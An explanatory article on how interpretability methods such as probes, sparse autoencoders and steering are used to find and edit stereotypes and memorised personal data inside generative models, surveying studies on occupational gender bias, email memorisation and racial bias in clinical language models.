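# Finding concepts inside generative models to reduce bias and to protect people whose data was memorised

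## How generative models come to hold stereotypes and personal details

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images or other content after training on very large collections of human-made examples, many of them copied from the web. They learn grammar, facts and visual style from these examples, along with social stereotypes and, in some cases, details about real individuals. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has produced methods for finding the internal patterns that correspond to these stereotypes and details. Researchers hope to use these methods to weaken a stereotype, or to delete someone's details, without retraining the whole model.

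An image generator may draw a woman every time someone asks for a portrait of a nurse. A language model given the opening lines of an old club newsletter may continue with the email address of the private person who edited it. That address is personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

### Training and generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 6.9 when *p* is 0.001. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the model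 picks a next token, appends it to the text and predicts again. After this training, developers usually train the model again on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, which shapes how it responds to users.

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. Chalkdust's *What a load of noise* describes these models as starting with pure randomness and gradually refining it into an image. In training, software adds random noise to a photograph step by step until only static remains, and the network learns to reverse the steps, guided by the photograph's caption. To generate an image, it starts from fresh static and a user's sentence. MIT's *Generative Models of Images* explains that the noise determines whatever the sentence leaves open, such as the camera angle. "A portrait of a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so different noise could in principle produce a man, but whether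 it ever does depends on what the network learned.

### What is inside

Both kinds of model are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion of these numbers. Together they encode what the model has internalised about language and knowledge, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page.

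The network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. A neuron computes one number in such a list. It multiplies each incoming number *x* by a parameter *w*, adds up the results and another parameter *b*, and applies a simple function *f* to the sum, which gives *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The list a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. Parameters stay fixed after training but activations change with every input, so most attempts to find a concept inside a model start with activations.

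A trained model's file contains billions of numbers, not database entries, so it has no list of email addresses and no entry headed "nurse". In a typical language model, about half of these numbers, called parameters, belong to feed-forward layers. According to the University of New Mexico, exactly what those layers compute is still something of an open question.

### A regularity and an item

A model learns the stereotype about nurses and the newsletter editor's personal details through the same training process, but they are different kinds of information.

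The association between nurses and women is a regularity in the real world. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour statistics showing that 87% of nurses are women. A model that links the word "nurse" to women therefore makes smaller errors in training than one that does not, but it can also leave men out entirely. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight image models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model drew 100 images of nurses for each of five prompt wordings, giving 3,000 images in total. At the US ratio, about 390 of the nurses would have been men, but none were.

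Image models can reverse the gender imbalances of the real workforce as well as exaggerate them. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image models. Women make up 82% of US social workers but only 22% of the social workers in the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Newer versions were not consistently more balanced. The share of men across all occupations was 77% in the oldest version, rose to 81% two versions later and then fell to 70%.

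Generative models pick up stereotypes partly because of how people assemble the training data. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, reports that in the validation part of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, men appear twice as often as women, and people with lighter skin more than ten times as often as people with darker skin. Better collection would reduce such gaps. But Xiang also argues that a model trained on every image in the world would still reflect a world in which men hold most leadership positions and women do most of the housework. If so, better collection cannot remove the stereotypes, and somebody has to decide what the model should draw instead. Deleting the link between gender and occupation is not obviously right either, since a model without it will give wrong answers about who works in hospitals.

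An email address comes from one document, or a handful, and learning it does nothing for the model's general grasp of language. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimate that the Pile, a public training collection of 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. For a hand-checked sample, they gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each address and let them continue with the most likely token at every step. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 19.6% of the addresses exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.3%. The test does not separate recall from guessing, though the result is much the same for the person who owns the address. Some of the matches may be good guesses, because an address often repeats a name and an employer that the preceding text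 has already mentioned.

### Why some items stay in the model

Repetition in the training data is the best-established reason that models memorise text. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the most widely corroborated result in the literature is that repeating a sample in training makes it easier to extract afterwards. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this under controlled conditions. They wrote biographies of invented people, including birthdays, universities and email addresses, and inserted each into the training text a random number of times, from 0 to 256. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger of their two model sizes needed fewer copies to memorise a biography. When the prompt contained the rest of a biography that had been inserted 16 times, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail almost every time.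 Training on five times as much text weakened the effect. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the tests found no memorisation at the end.

A model can also copy text that appears only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) looked at long passages that a language model called Comma copied from its training data when writing without a prompt. Of these passages, 40% began with text that occurs at least 100 times in the data, and 18% began with text that occurs only once.

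Text that occurs only once in the training data seems more likely to be memorised if it is unusual. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that training examples with more rare words were memorised more strongly. One small model, trained mostly on English, reproduced an entire Japanese sequence when prompted with a single token, although the sequence was just one of 260,000 training samples. The error formula suggests that this happens because general knowledge of English already predicts most of an ordinary sentence, so storing that sentence would reduce the error only slightly. An unusual string of characters keeps producing large errors until the parameters encode it.

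*SoK*, a survey of the field (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), describes the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's "long-tail" theory, which holds that a good model has to memorise some of its training data. Natural data contains many rare cases, and memorising one helps the model when it meets another of the same kind. But some rare examples are worthless, and during training they look statistically the same as the useful ones. A process that retains an obscure fact about a rare disease may therefore also retain the newsletter editor's address.

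The common claim that outliers run the greatest risk has decent support for text but rather poor support for images. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 10,000 photographs of faces and recorded when it first reproduced each one. It reproduced faces with common features first and unusual faces later. The same order appeared in artificial data where every training example was unique, so removing duplicates does not by itself protect anyone. The study measured which items a model reproduces earliest rather than which it stores most strongly, so it does not flatly contradict the findings on text. The researchers leave open whether language models behave the same way.

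### Why testing outputs is not enough

The obvious way to find out what a model holds is to prompt it and examine its outputs. If a test produces a leaked address or 3,000 female nurses, it shows that the model holds that personal detail or stereotype, but a test that produces neither is much weaker evidence that the model holds none.

One difficulty is the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size that Wei and colleagues used, allows roughly 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Testers therefore have to sample, and small differences in wording can change the results greatly. When Vandewiele and colleagues varied one adjective in their request to Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of paramedics drawn as men ranged from 21% to 94%. FLUX.1-dev drew 5% of surgeons as men for a "beautiful" portrait and 67% for a "corporate" one. An auditor who tried only one of those words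 would badly misjudge the model. Gupta and Brown found that the newest version of Stable Diffusion they tested was more sensitive to wording than the oldest, even though it drew the smallest share of men.

A language model can avoid stereotypes when a question names a social group but still apply them when the question only hints at the group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about two people where the text gave no basis for choosing between them, so the right answer was "unknown". It scored the replies from −1 to +1, with zero for no bias and positive numbers for stereotyped choices. Eight open-weight models averaged 0.05 when the text named the social groups and 0.31 when it only hinted at them. One model declined to answer about "a Muslim" or about "Mohammed", but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. When irrelevant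 details, such as a blue pen, replaced the hints, the models correctly answered "unknown" in at least 93% of cases, so the hints were causing the stereotyped answers. The effect was weakest for gender, and three commercial models scored no higher than 0.10. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of language models, but a good score on direct questions is poor evidence that a model no longer holds the association.

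Personal details behave in a similar way. Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs under made-up usernames and tested whether the model could connect each username with the personality described in the chats. The model did about as well as chance when given a username and ten candidate personalities, but picked correctly up to 34% of the time when given a personality and ten candidate usernames. Because only one direction of questioning revealed the link, they treat any such test as a lower bound on what a model has memorised. The newsletter editor might ask a chatbot for the address and be reassured when it refuses, even though prompting it with the opening lines of the newsletter would still produce the address.

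### The hope, in four steps

If a model's outputs can show that it holds a stereotype or personal detail, but never that it doesn't, it makes sense to look in its activations. Researchers plan to do this roughly as follows.

1. **Detect the concept.** Find a pattern in the activations that corresponds to "female nurse", or to the editor. The main tools are probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate patterns without labels.
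2. **Show that it drives the output.** A pattern can accompany an output without producing it. The test is to change the pattern while the model runs and see whether men begin to appear among the nurses, or whether the address stops coming out.
3. **Edit it.** Weaken or remove the pattern, either each time the model runs or permanently in the parameters, while leaving alone what the model knows about hospitals and about other people's newsletters.
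4. **Verify the result.** Check that the stereotype or the address has gone, and that nothing else of value went with it.

The last step is harder than it looks. After an edit stops the model from giving the address in response to the newsletter's opening lines, another prompt may still produce it, and the 10⁴⁷ possible prompts are too many to test. The same problem led researchers to look inside the model in the first place.

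## What a concept inside a model is, and how it is found automatically

Researchers usually treat a concept, such as "female nurse", as a direction in the space of a model's activations. An activation is a list of numbers that can be read as coordinates. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and 2,304 numbers give a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the model represents that concept for that input.

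Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state this "linear representation hypothesis" as a sum:

a ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

Here *a* is the activation, each *w* is the fixed direction of one concept, and each *s* is the strength of that concept in the current input. Most strengths are zero for any one input because most concepts are irrelevant to it, as volcanoes are to a sentence about a hospital ward. The hypothesis is an approximation. For example, some models seem to represent the number of characters in a line along a curve, which no single direction can describe.

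### Why a single neuron is the wrong unit

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a model can store concepts along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model stores "nurse" along the first neuron's axis and "chess" along the second's. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles and the layer has lost no information, so we can still separate the two concepts by measuring activity along those directions instead of one neuron at a time.

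A neuron that reliably detects one thing may still have little effect on a model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found neurons that respond to French text. Switching off one such neuron raised error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The other reason is that a language model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons in a layer. A layer with two neurons, for example, has room for only two arrows at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a small network could compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then recover it, provided that the network was slightly nonlinear. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, using arrows that overlap, is called superposition.

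Take three concepts that rarely occur together and place their arrows 120 degrees apart:

- nurse: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- volcano: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that expresses the nurse concept at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). We read off a concept by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's arrow and adding the results. This gives 2 for nurse, −1 for chess and −1 for volcano. The negative readings are interference from the overlap between the arrows. Replacing every negative reading with zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which correctly recovers the strengths of all three concepts from two numbers.

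This arrangement fails when concepts appear in the same text. If nurse has strength 2 and chess has strength 1, the sum is (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). The readings are then 1.5 for nurse, about 0 for chess and −1.5 for volcano, so chess goes undetected. If all three concepts are equally strong, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that text from one containing none of them. The arrangement is useful only because concepts rarely appear together. Small networks learn it during training without being designed to.

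Superposition also makes it hard to prove that a concept is absent. Shi and colleagues analyse a case in which two concepts share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, a nonlinear readout recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are. A poor result on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer holds the newsletter editor's details.

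### Finding a concept that someone has named

A probe is the simplest way to find a direction, and it needs labelled examples. To find "nurse", a researcher would:

1. collect texts about nurses and texts about other things, and label them;
2. run each text through the model and save the activation at one layer;
3. fit a direction *w* and a number *c* so that *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *c*) is close to 1 for the nurse texts and close to 0 for the others, where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
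4. check the predictions on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The difference in means needs the same labels but no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the nurse texts, averages those of the other texts, and subtracts the second average from the first, which cancels out whatever the two sets have in common. If the averages are (3.0, 1.2) and (1.0, 1.0), the direction is (2.0, 0.2).

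Any other difference between the examples with the concept and those without it also becomes part of the direction, which is a particular problem in work on bias. If most of the nurses in the sample are women, the "nurse" direction will be partly a "woman" direction, and the researcher may mistake a gender stereotype in the sample for one in the model. Balancing the examples helps, but only with the traits the researcher chose to balance.

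A successful probe also shows only that information can be read from the activations, even if the model never uses it. Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues describe, probes on a model with random parameters scored 0.89 at predicting castling rights. These rights correlate with the move number, so predicting them did not require any understanding of the board.

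### Finding concepts that nobody has named

A sparse autoencoder dispenses with labels. It is a small separate network that takes in a model's activations and tries to rebuild each one from a few pieces chosen from a very large stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version called the k-sparse autoencoder, which has three formulas:

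z = TopK(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖a − â‖²

The encoder, W_enc, is a table of numbers with one row per feature. It turns the activation *a*, minus an offset *b*, into one score per feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, is a second table, in which each column is one feature's direction. The reconstruction *â* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its score after TopK, plus the offset *b*. The loss is the squared distance between *a* and *â*, and training adjusts both tables and the offset to reduce it.

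Suppose that training has found the three arrows above, and that they form both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec. Let the activation be *a* = (2.6, 1.2), with *b* = (0.5, 1.0) and *k* = 1.

1. Subtracting the offset gives (2.1, 0.2).
2. The encoder scores are 2.1 for the first feature, −0.88 for the second and −1.22 for the third.
3. TopK keeps only the largest, so *z* = (2.1, 0, 0).
4. The decoder returns 2.1 × (1, 0) + (0.5, 1.0) = (2.6, 1.0).
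5. The reconstruction misses by (0, 0.2), and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

The network is not told which concepts to look for, such as nurses. Researchers hope that when it can use only a few features at a time, the most efficient features will be the concepts that the model itself uses. Other versions control sparsity differently, for instance by penalising the sum of the scores or by giving each feature its own threshold.

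Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder stop responding to any input. The researchers cut this to 7% by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training the unresponsive features to predict the remaining reconstruction error. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

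### Ablation and steering

Once a feature has a direction, researchers can change it while the model runs. Write *z*ᵢ for the feature's score on the current input and *d*ᵢ for its direction. Ablation sets the score to zero, which removes the feature's contribution from the activation:

a′ = a − zᵢdᵢ

Steering either adds a chosen amount of the direction or rescales what is already there:

a′ = a + αdᵢ  or  a′ = a + czᵢdᵢ

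A positive α pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. In the second form, *c* = 0 changes nothing, *c* = 1 doubles the feature and *c* = −1 ablates it. Ablating a probe's direction *v*, scaled to length 1, gives a′ = a − (v·a)v.

Ablating "nurse" in the worked example changes the vector from (2.6, 1.2) to (0.5, 1.2), and the later layers use the new vector. Because the arrows overlap, the edit also unintentionally changes the score for "chess" from −0.88 to 0.17. Superposition makes some similar side effects likely in real models.

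Ablation directly measures a feature's effect on the output, but each feature needs a separate run. Researchers often estimate the effect from gradients instead, as in some work on image generators. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a footnote in a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which such estimates matched ablation results much better than the strength of a feature's response did. A privacy feature therefore needs a causal test as well as a plausible label.

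### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder returns tens of thousands of numbered directions, called features, which are too many to name by hand, so researchers use a language model to name them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a description of what the passages had in common. They then drew 100 test passages, of which 50 activated the feature and 50 did not. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description and the test passages, predicted which passages would activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would score 0.5.

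A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on an older version of the test because it covers every case in which the feature responds, and the test gives little weight to the many cases in which the feature does not respond. A "nurse" label on a feature that responds only to female nurses would be too broad in the same way, and would hide the link to gender that an auditor is looking for.

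The images that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead about what it represents. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to images of synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite views. One feature stood for pale staining in tissue, but the images that activated it most were empty slides. On tissue images, labels based on the most extreme examples had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for labels based on a wider range. Chance is 50%. When the labelling model was given directions from probes for known facial attributes, its labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. The best result for features from sparse autoencoders on faces was 67.2%, which suggests that the labelling model was not the main limit.

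### How much of this is automatic

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody specified in advance. People still choose the layer, the training text, the number of features and *k*, and have to decide which of the results count as bias.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this difference. By then sparse autoencoders had done badly in two large comparisons, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had announced that it would give them lower priority. In one comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and those that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the raw activations. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the autoencoder at detecting a concept, and both prompting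 and further training beat it at making a model talk about one.

In all of these tasks, the researcher already knows which concept to detect or promote. Peng and colleagues argue that an autoencoder should be expected to struggle here, since its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation and there are many other ways to act on a known concept. In the successes they cite, researchers used an autoencoder to find candidate concepts they had not specified in advance, such as those in a headline that predict clicks or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. The paper recommends the same use in fairness audits, to find unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs.

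The distinction seems right, and it is a useful way to divide up the problems in this field. The link between nurses and women is already known, so a probe or a difference in means is the natural first choice for weakening it. A search without labels might lead someone to test "a person who prays five times a day", the kind of hint that set off stereotypes in the experiments of Vedula and colleagues, whereas a list of religious groups would not. The distinction is not absolute, since Peng and colleagues themselves note a growing number of good results on known concepts.

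Researchers can't easily measure how much an unlabelled search misses in a language model, because no complete list of the model's concepts exists. Chess is a useful substitute because they can list the facts about a board. Shi and colleagues report that in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 for how well single features matched those facts, while probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The model had nearly all of the information, but the unlabelled search found about half of it. So an audit that finds no feature for a stereotype does not show that the model lacks the stereotype.

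### Readable features from random networks

The argument for discovery assumes that a readable feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption with models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

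The scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for small models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token fed to a trained model with fresh noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

This control suggests that the readable features come from structure already in the text, much of which a random network passes on. The word "nurse" enters the network as the same numbers each time, so a feature that responds to "nurse" can exist even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In random models, features tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more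 abstract concepts. The researchers therefore claim only that average label scores cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. In an audit, a feature called "nurse" is not evidence of a stereotype about nurses.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth design, the TopK version described above, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

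That last result matters more for privacy than for bias. A gender stereotype appears in millions of documents, while the newsletter editor appears in one or a few. If real models resemble the artificial data, a general-purpose autoencoder is far more likely to contain a feature for the stereotype than one for the editor.

The researchers then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed the encoder at random values, fixed the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start. The differences were small:

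| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck, which would explain the second row. The third row is more worrying for anyone who hopes to edit a model, but it comes from the version whose directions could move. They could move more than "slightly" suggests, because a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting point. When the decoder stayed completely fixed, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even then, training could still adjust some other parts, as it could in every version.

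Other tests do separate learned features from random ones. Autoencoders trained on a randomised chess model scored 0.11, compared with 0.48 for those trained on the real model. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues edited the features that a small model uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence. Autoencoders with fixed random directions did markedly worse in that experiment. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, and the evidence supports little more than that. A claim to have found a bias or privacy feature needs a random baseline, because a label alone is rarely a good reason to trust a feature.

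### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues examined individual features instead of averages. They used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and a public set of autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels.

Some features behaved as their labels described. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering it upwards made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret and sadness made the model continue cheerful prompts in a melancholy tone.

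Other labels were wrong, though their wording didn't show it. A late-layer feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Steering it downwards made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A "Morocco" feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled "climate change and its impacts" was active on 97% of tokens. Similarly, an edit aimed at one memorised person could also affect everyone whose name shares a few letters with theirs.

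Choosing among similar features was no easier. The 32 layers contained more than 150 features whose labels mentioned coffee, five of them in a single layer. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each of those five labels, but the intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. This may be partly because researchers choose the number of features. In the Anthropic study, one "San Francisco" feature became two in a larger autoencoder and eleven in a still larger one, so "nurse" may not have a single feature either.

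The effect of steering also depended on its strength. With a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, hot tea at 6, and tea with faltering grammar at 8.

Ronge and colleagues say that these are selected examples, so they do not show what share of features fail. They do show that failures are easy to find, and that a label does not reliably describe what an edit will do. The researchers recommend spending less effort on what a feature represents and more on measuring how changing the feature affects the output. That is surely the right priority for removing a stereotype or an address, although it gives up part of the original hope of knowing what an edit would do before trying it on every prompt.

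### Newer detection methods

Ordinary autoencoders allow only positive scores, so they tend to split an axis such as male and female into two separate features, or to lose one end of it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign. One of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", so a researcher can adjust gender in either direction with a single feature. Across four language models, the method matched or beat the difference in means, although it learned its features without labels.

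Another fault is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A "woman" feature might fail to activate on a text about a female nurse because a narrower feature already covers it, and an auditor would miss the connection. The Matryoshka autoencoder trains a small set of features to reconstruct the activation on its own before larger sets add detail. According to Shi and colleagues, this cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in a test with features for the first letter of a word. Nobody appears to have run the same test with social groups.

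The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, finds concepts without an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues, whose report Shi and colleagues summarise, calculated how small changes to an activation would alter a model's chance of producing each token in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. They averaged the results over many contexts to get one direction per token, so each direction is already labelled by its token.

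The researchers then split the activation for a concept into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet when they replaced it with the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. Training an autoencoder to minimise squared error favours the remainder because it holds most of the variation. In a separate case, one autoencoder used 593 features to represent a direction that barely affected the output.

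The Jacobian-lens results come from proprietary models, and no one has replicated them yet. The method also starts from single tokens. This works for "nurse", but a private individual's name usually takes several tokens, so the method would not give the newsletter editor a direction of their own.

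## Biased associations in language models

An internal link between a social group and a trait is a biased association when the task does not warrant it. A model's link between nurses and women is useful when someone asks about the US workforce, but it is biased when the model ranks applicants for a nursing job and the link lowers a man's score. The link can be the same inside the model in both cases, so identifying a bias from activations also requires specifying the task.

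Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three open-weight models to guess a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers found neurons that push the output towards words such as "Asian" and "Chinese", and reversed their effect while the model ran. The model then stopped labelling the misclassified patients as Asian, and labelled about 80% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that bias lies in how a model applies its knowledge about race, not in the knowledge itself. This seems right, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the models had only three labels to choose from and suppressing one is bound to help in cases where that label was wrong.

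A model can treat two groups differently without having the stereotype one would expect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race and gender, along with an instruction not to discriminate. Gaps in interview rates were close to zero in simple tests, but grew to as much as 12% when the prompt added a real company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and persisted after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from one company's description. However, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found one model that favoured White-coded and male-coded names.

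### When an illness is more common in one group

In medicine, it is hard to distinguish bias from knowledge. Gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy) and uterine fibroids (non-cancerous growths in the womb) are more common among Black patients, so a model that links these conditions with Black patients has learned a true association.

Suppose that a condition affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, and that a symptom is nine times as likely in people who have the condition as in people who don't. A patient with the symptom then has a 50% chance of having the condition if they are in the first group and a 32% chance if they are in the second, so ignoring the group would throw away information. But if the patient instead has a scan result that is 1,000 times as likely in people with the condition, the chances are 99% and 98%, and the group hardly matters.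 Race therefore deserves less weight as evidence about the individual accumulates.

A model is wrong to rely on race if it gives race more weight than the real difference between racial groups supports. It is also wrong to do so when the task is to report what one patient's notes contain, because a statistic about other people is not in the notes. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) uses tasks of this second type for its most realistic tests.

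Ahsan and Wallace also explain why they did not aim for demographic parity, a common fairness standard that requires a model to answer "yes" at the same rate for every group. Among 1,000 patients from each of the two groups above, a perfect test flags 100 in the first and 50 in the second, which violates parity. To satisfy parity, the test must either miss sick people in the first group or flag healthy people in the second. Ahsan and Wallace cite earlier clinical research in which enforcing parity risked making a model ignore relevant medical facts that correlate with race. Instead of enforcing parity, they change only the stated race in a patient's notes and see whether the answer changes.

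In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) have auditors specify before testing whether the output for each task should stay the same when a concept changes (invariance) or change with it (dependence). For a set of medical exam questions, the researchers discarded every question in which biological sex could affect the answer, then required invariance to gender on the rest. Most models' accuracy on these questions differed by less than 1% between groups.

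Equal treatment can be the wrong answer outside medicine too. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out that compulsory military service in the US applies only to men. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise such differences, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may make models do worse on these questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) attributes some of the failures to models treating everyone alike by default, even though they may recognise the difference. Asking them to identify relevant differences before deciding significantly improved results across ten models.

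### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They collected hospital discharge summaries from adults who described themselves as Black or White, and ran them through each model and a public sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest score across all tokens. They then trained a probe to predict race from these scores, with a penalty for using many features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the probe could not rely on explicit mentions alone.

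In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to mentions of "African-American". On its own, it ranked a random Black patient's summary above a random White patient's 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers call this a strong correlation, which overstates the result for the smaller model.

The feature also responded to preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. A single feature can mix real differences in prevalence with stigmatising associations, and ablating it would weaken both. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

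A feature's label depends on the text used to name it, and the public labels for the autoencoder's features were often useless in a hospital. In clinical notes, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to "bypass". The researchers had a language model write new labels based on clinical text, and the vehicle feature's label changed to medical procedures and replacements.

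To test whether the race feature affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace steered the models with it. They added the feature to the activation, scaled to 0.03 times the activation's largest feature score in the smaller model and 0.06 times in the larger. They gave each model 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers to the question about belligerence by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering towards "White" lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

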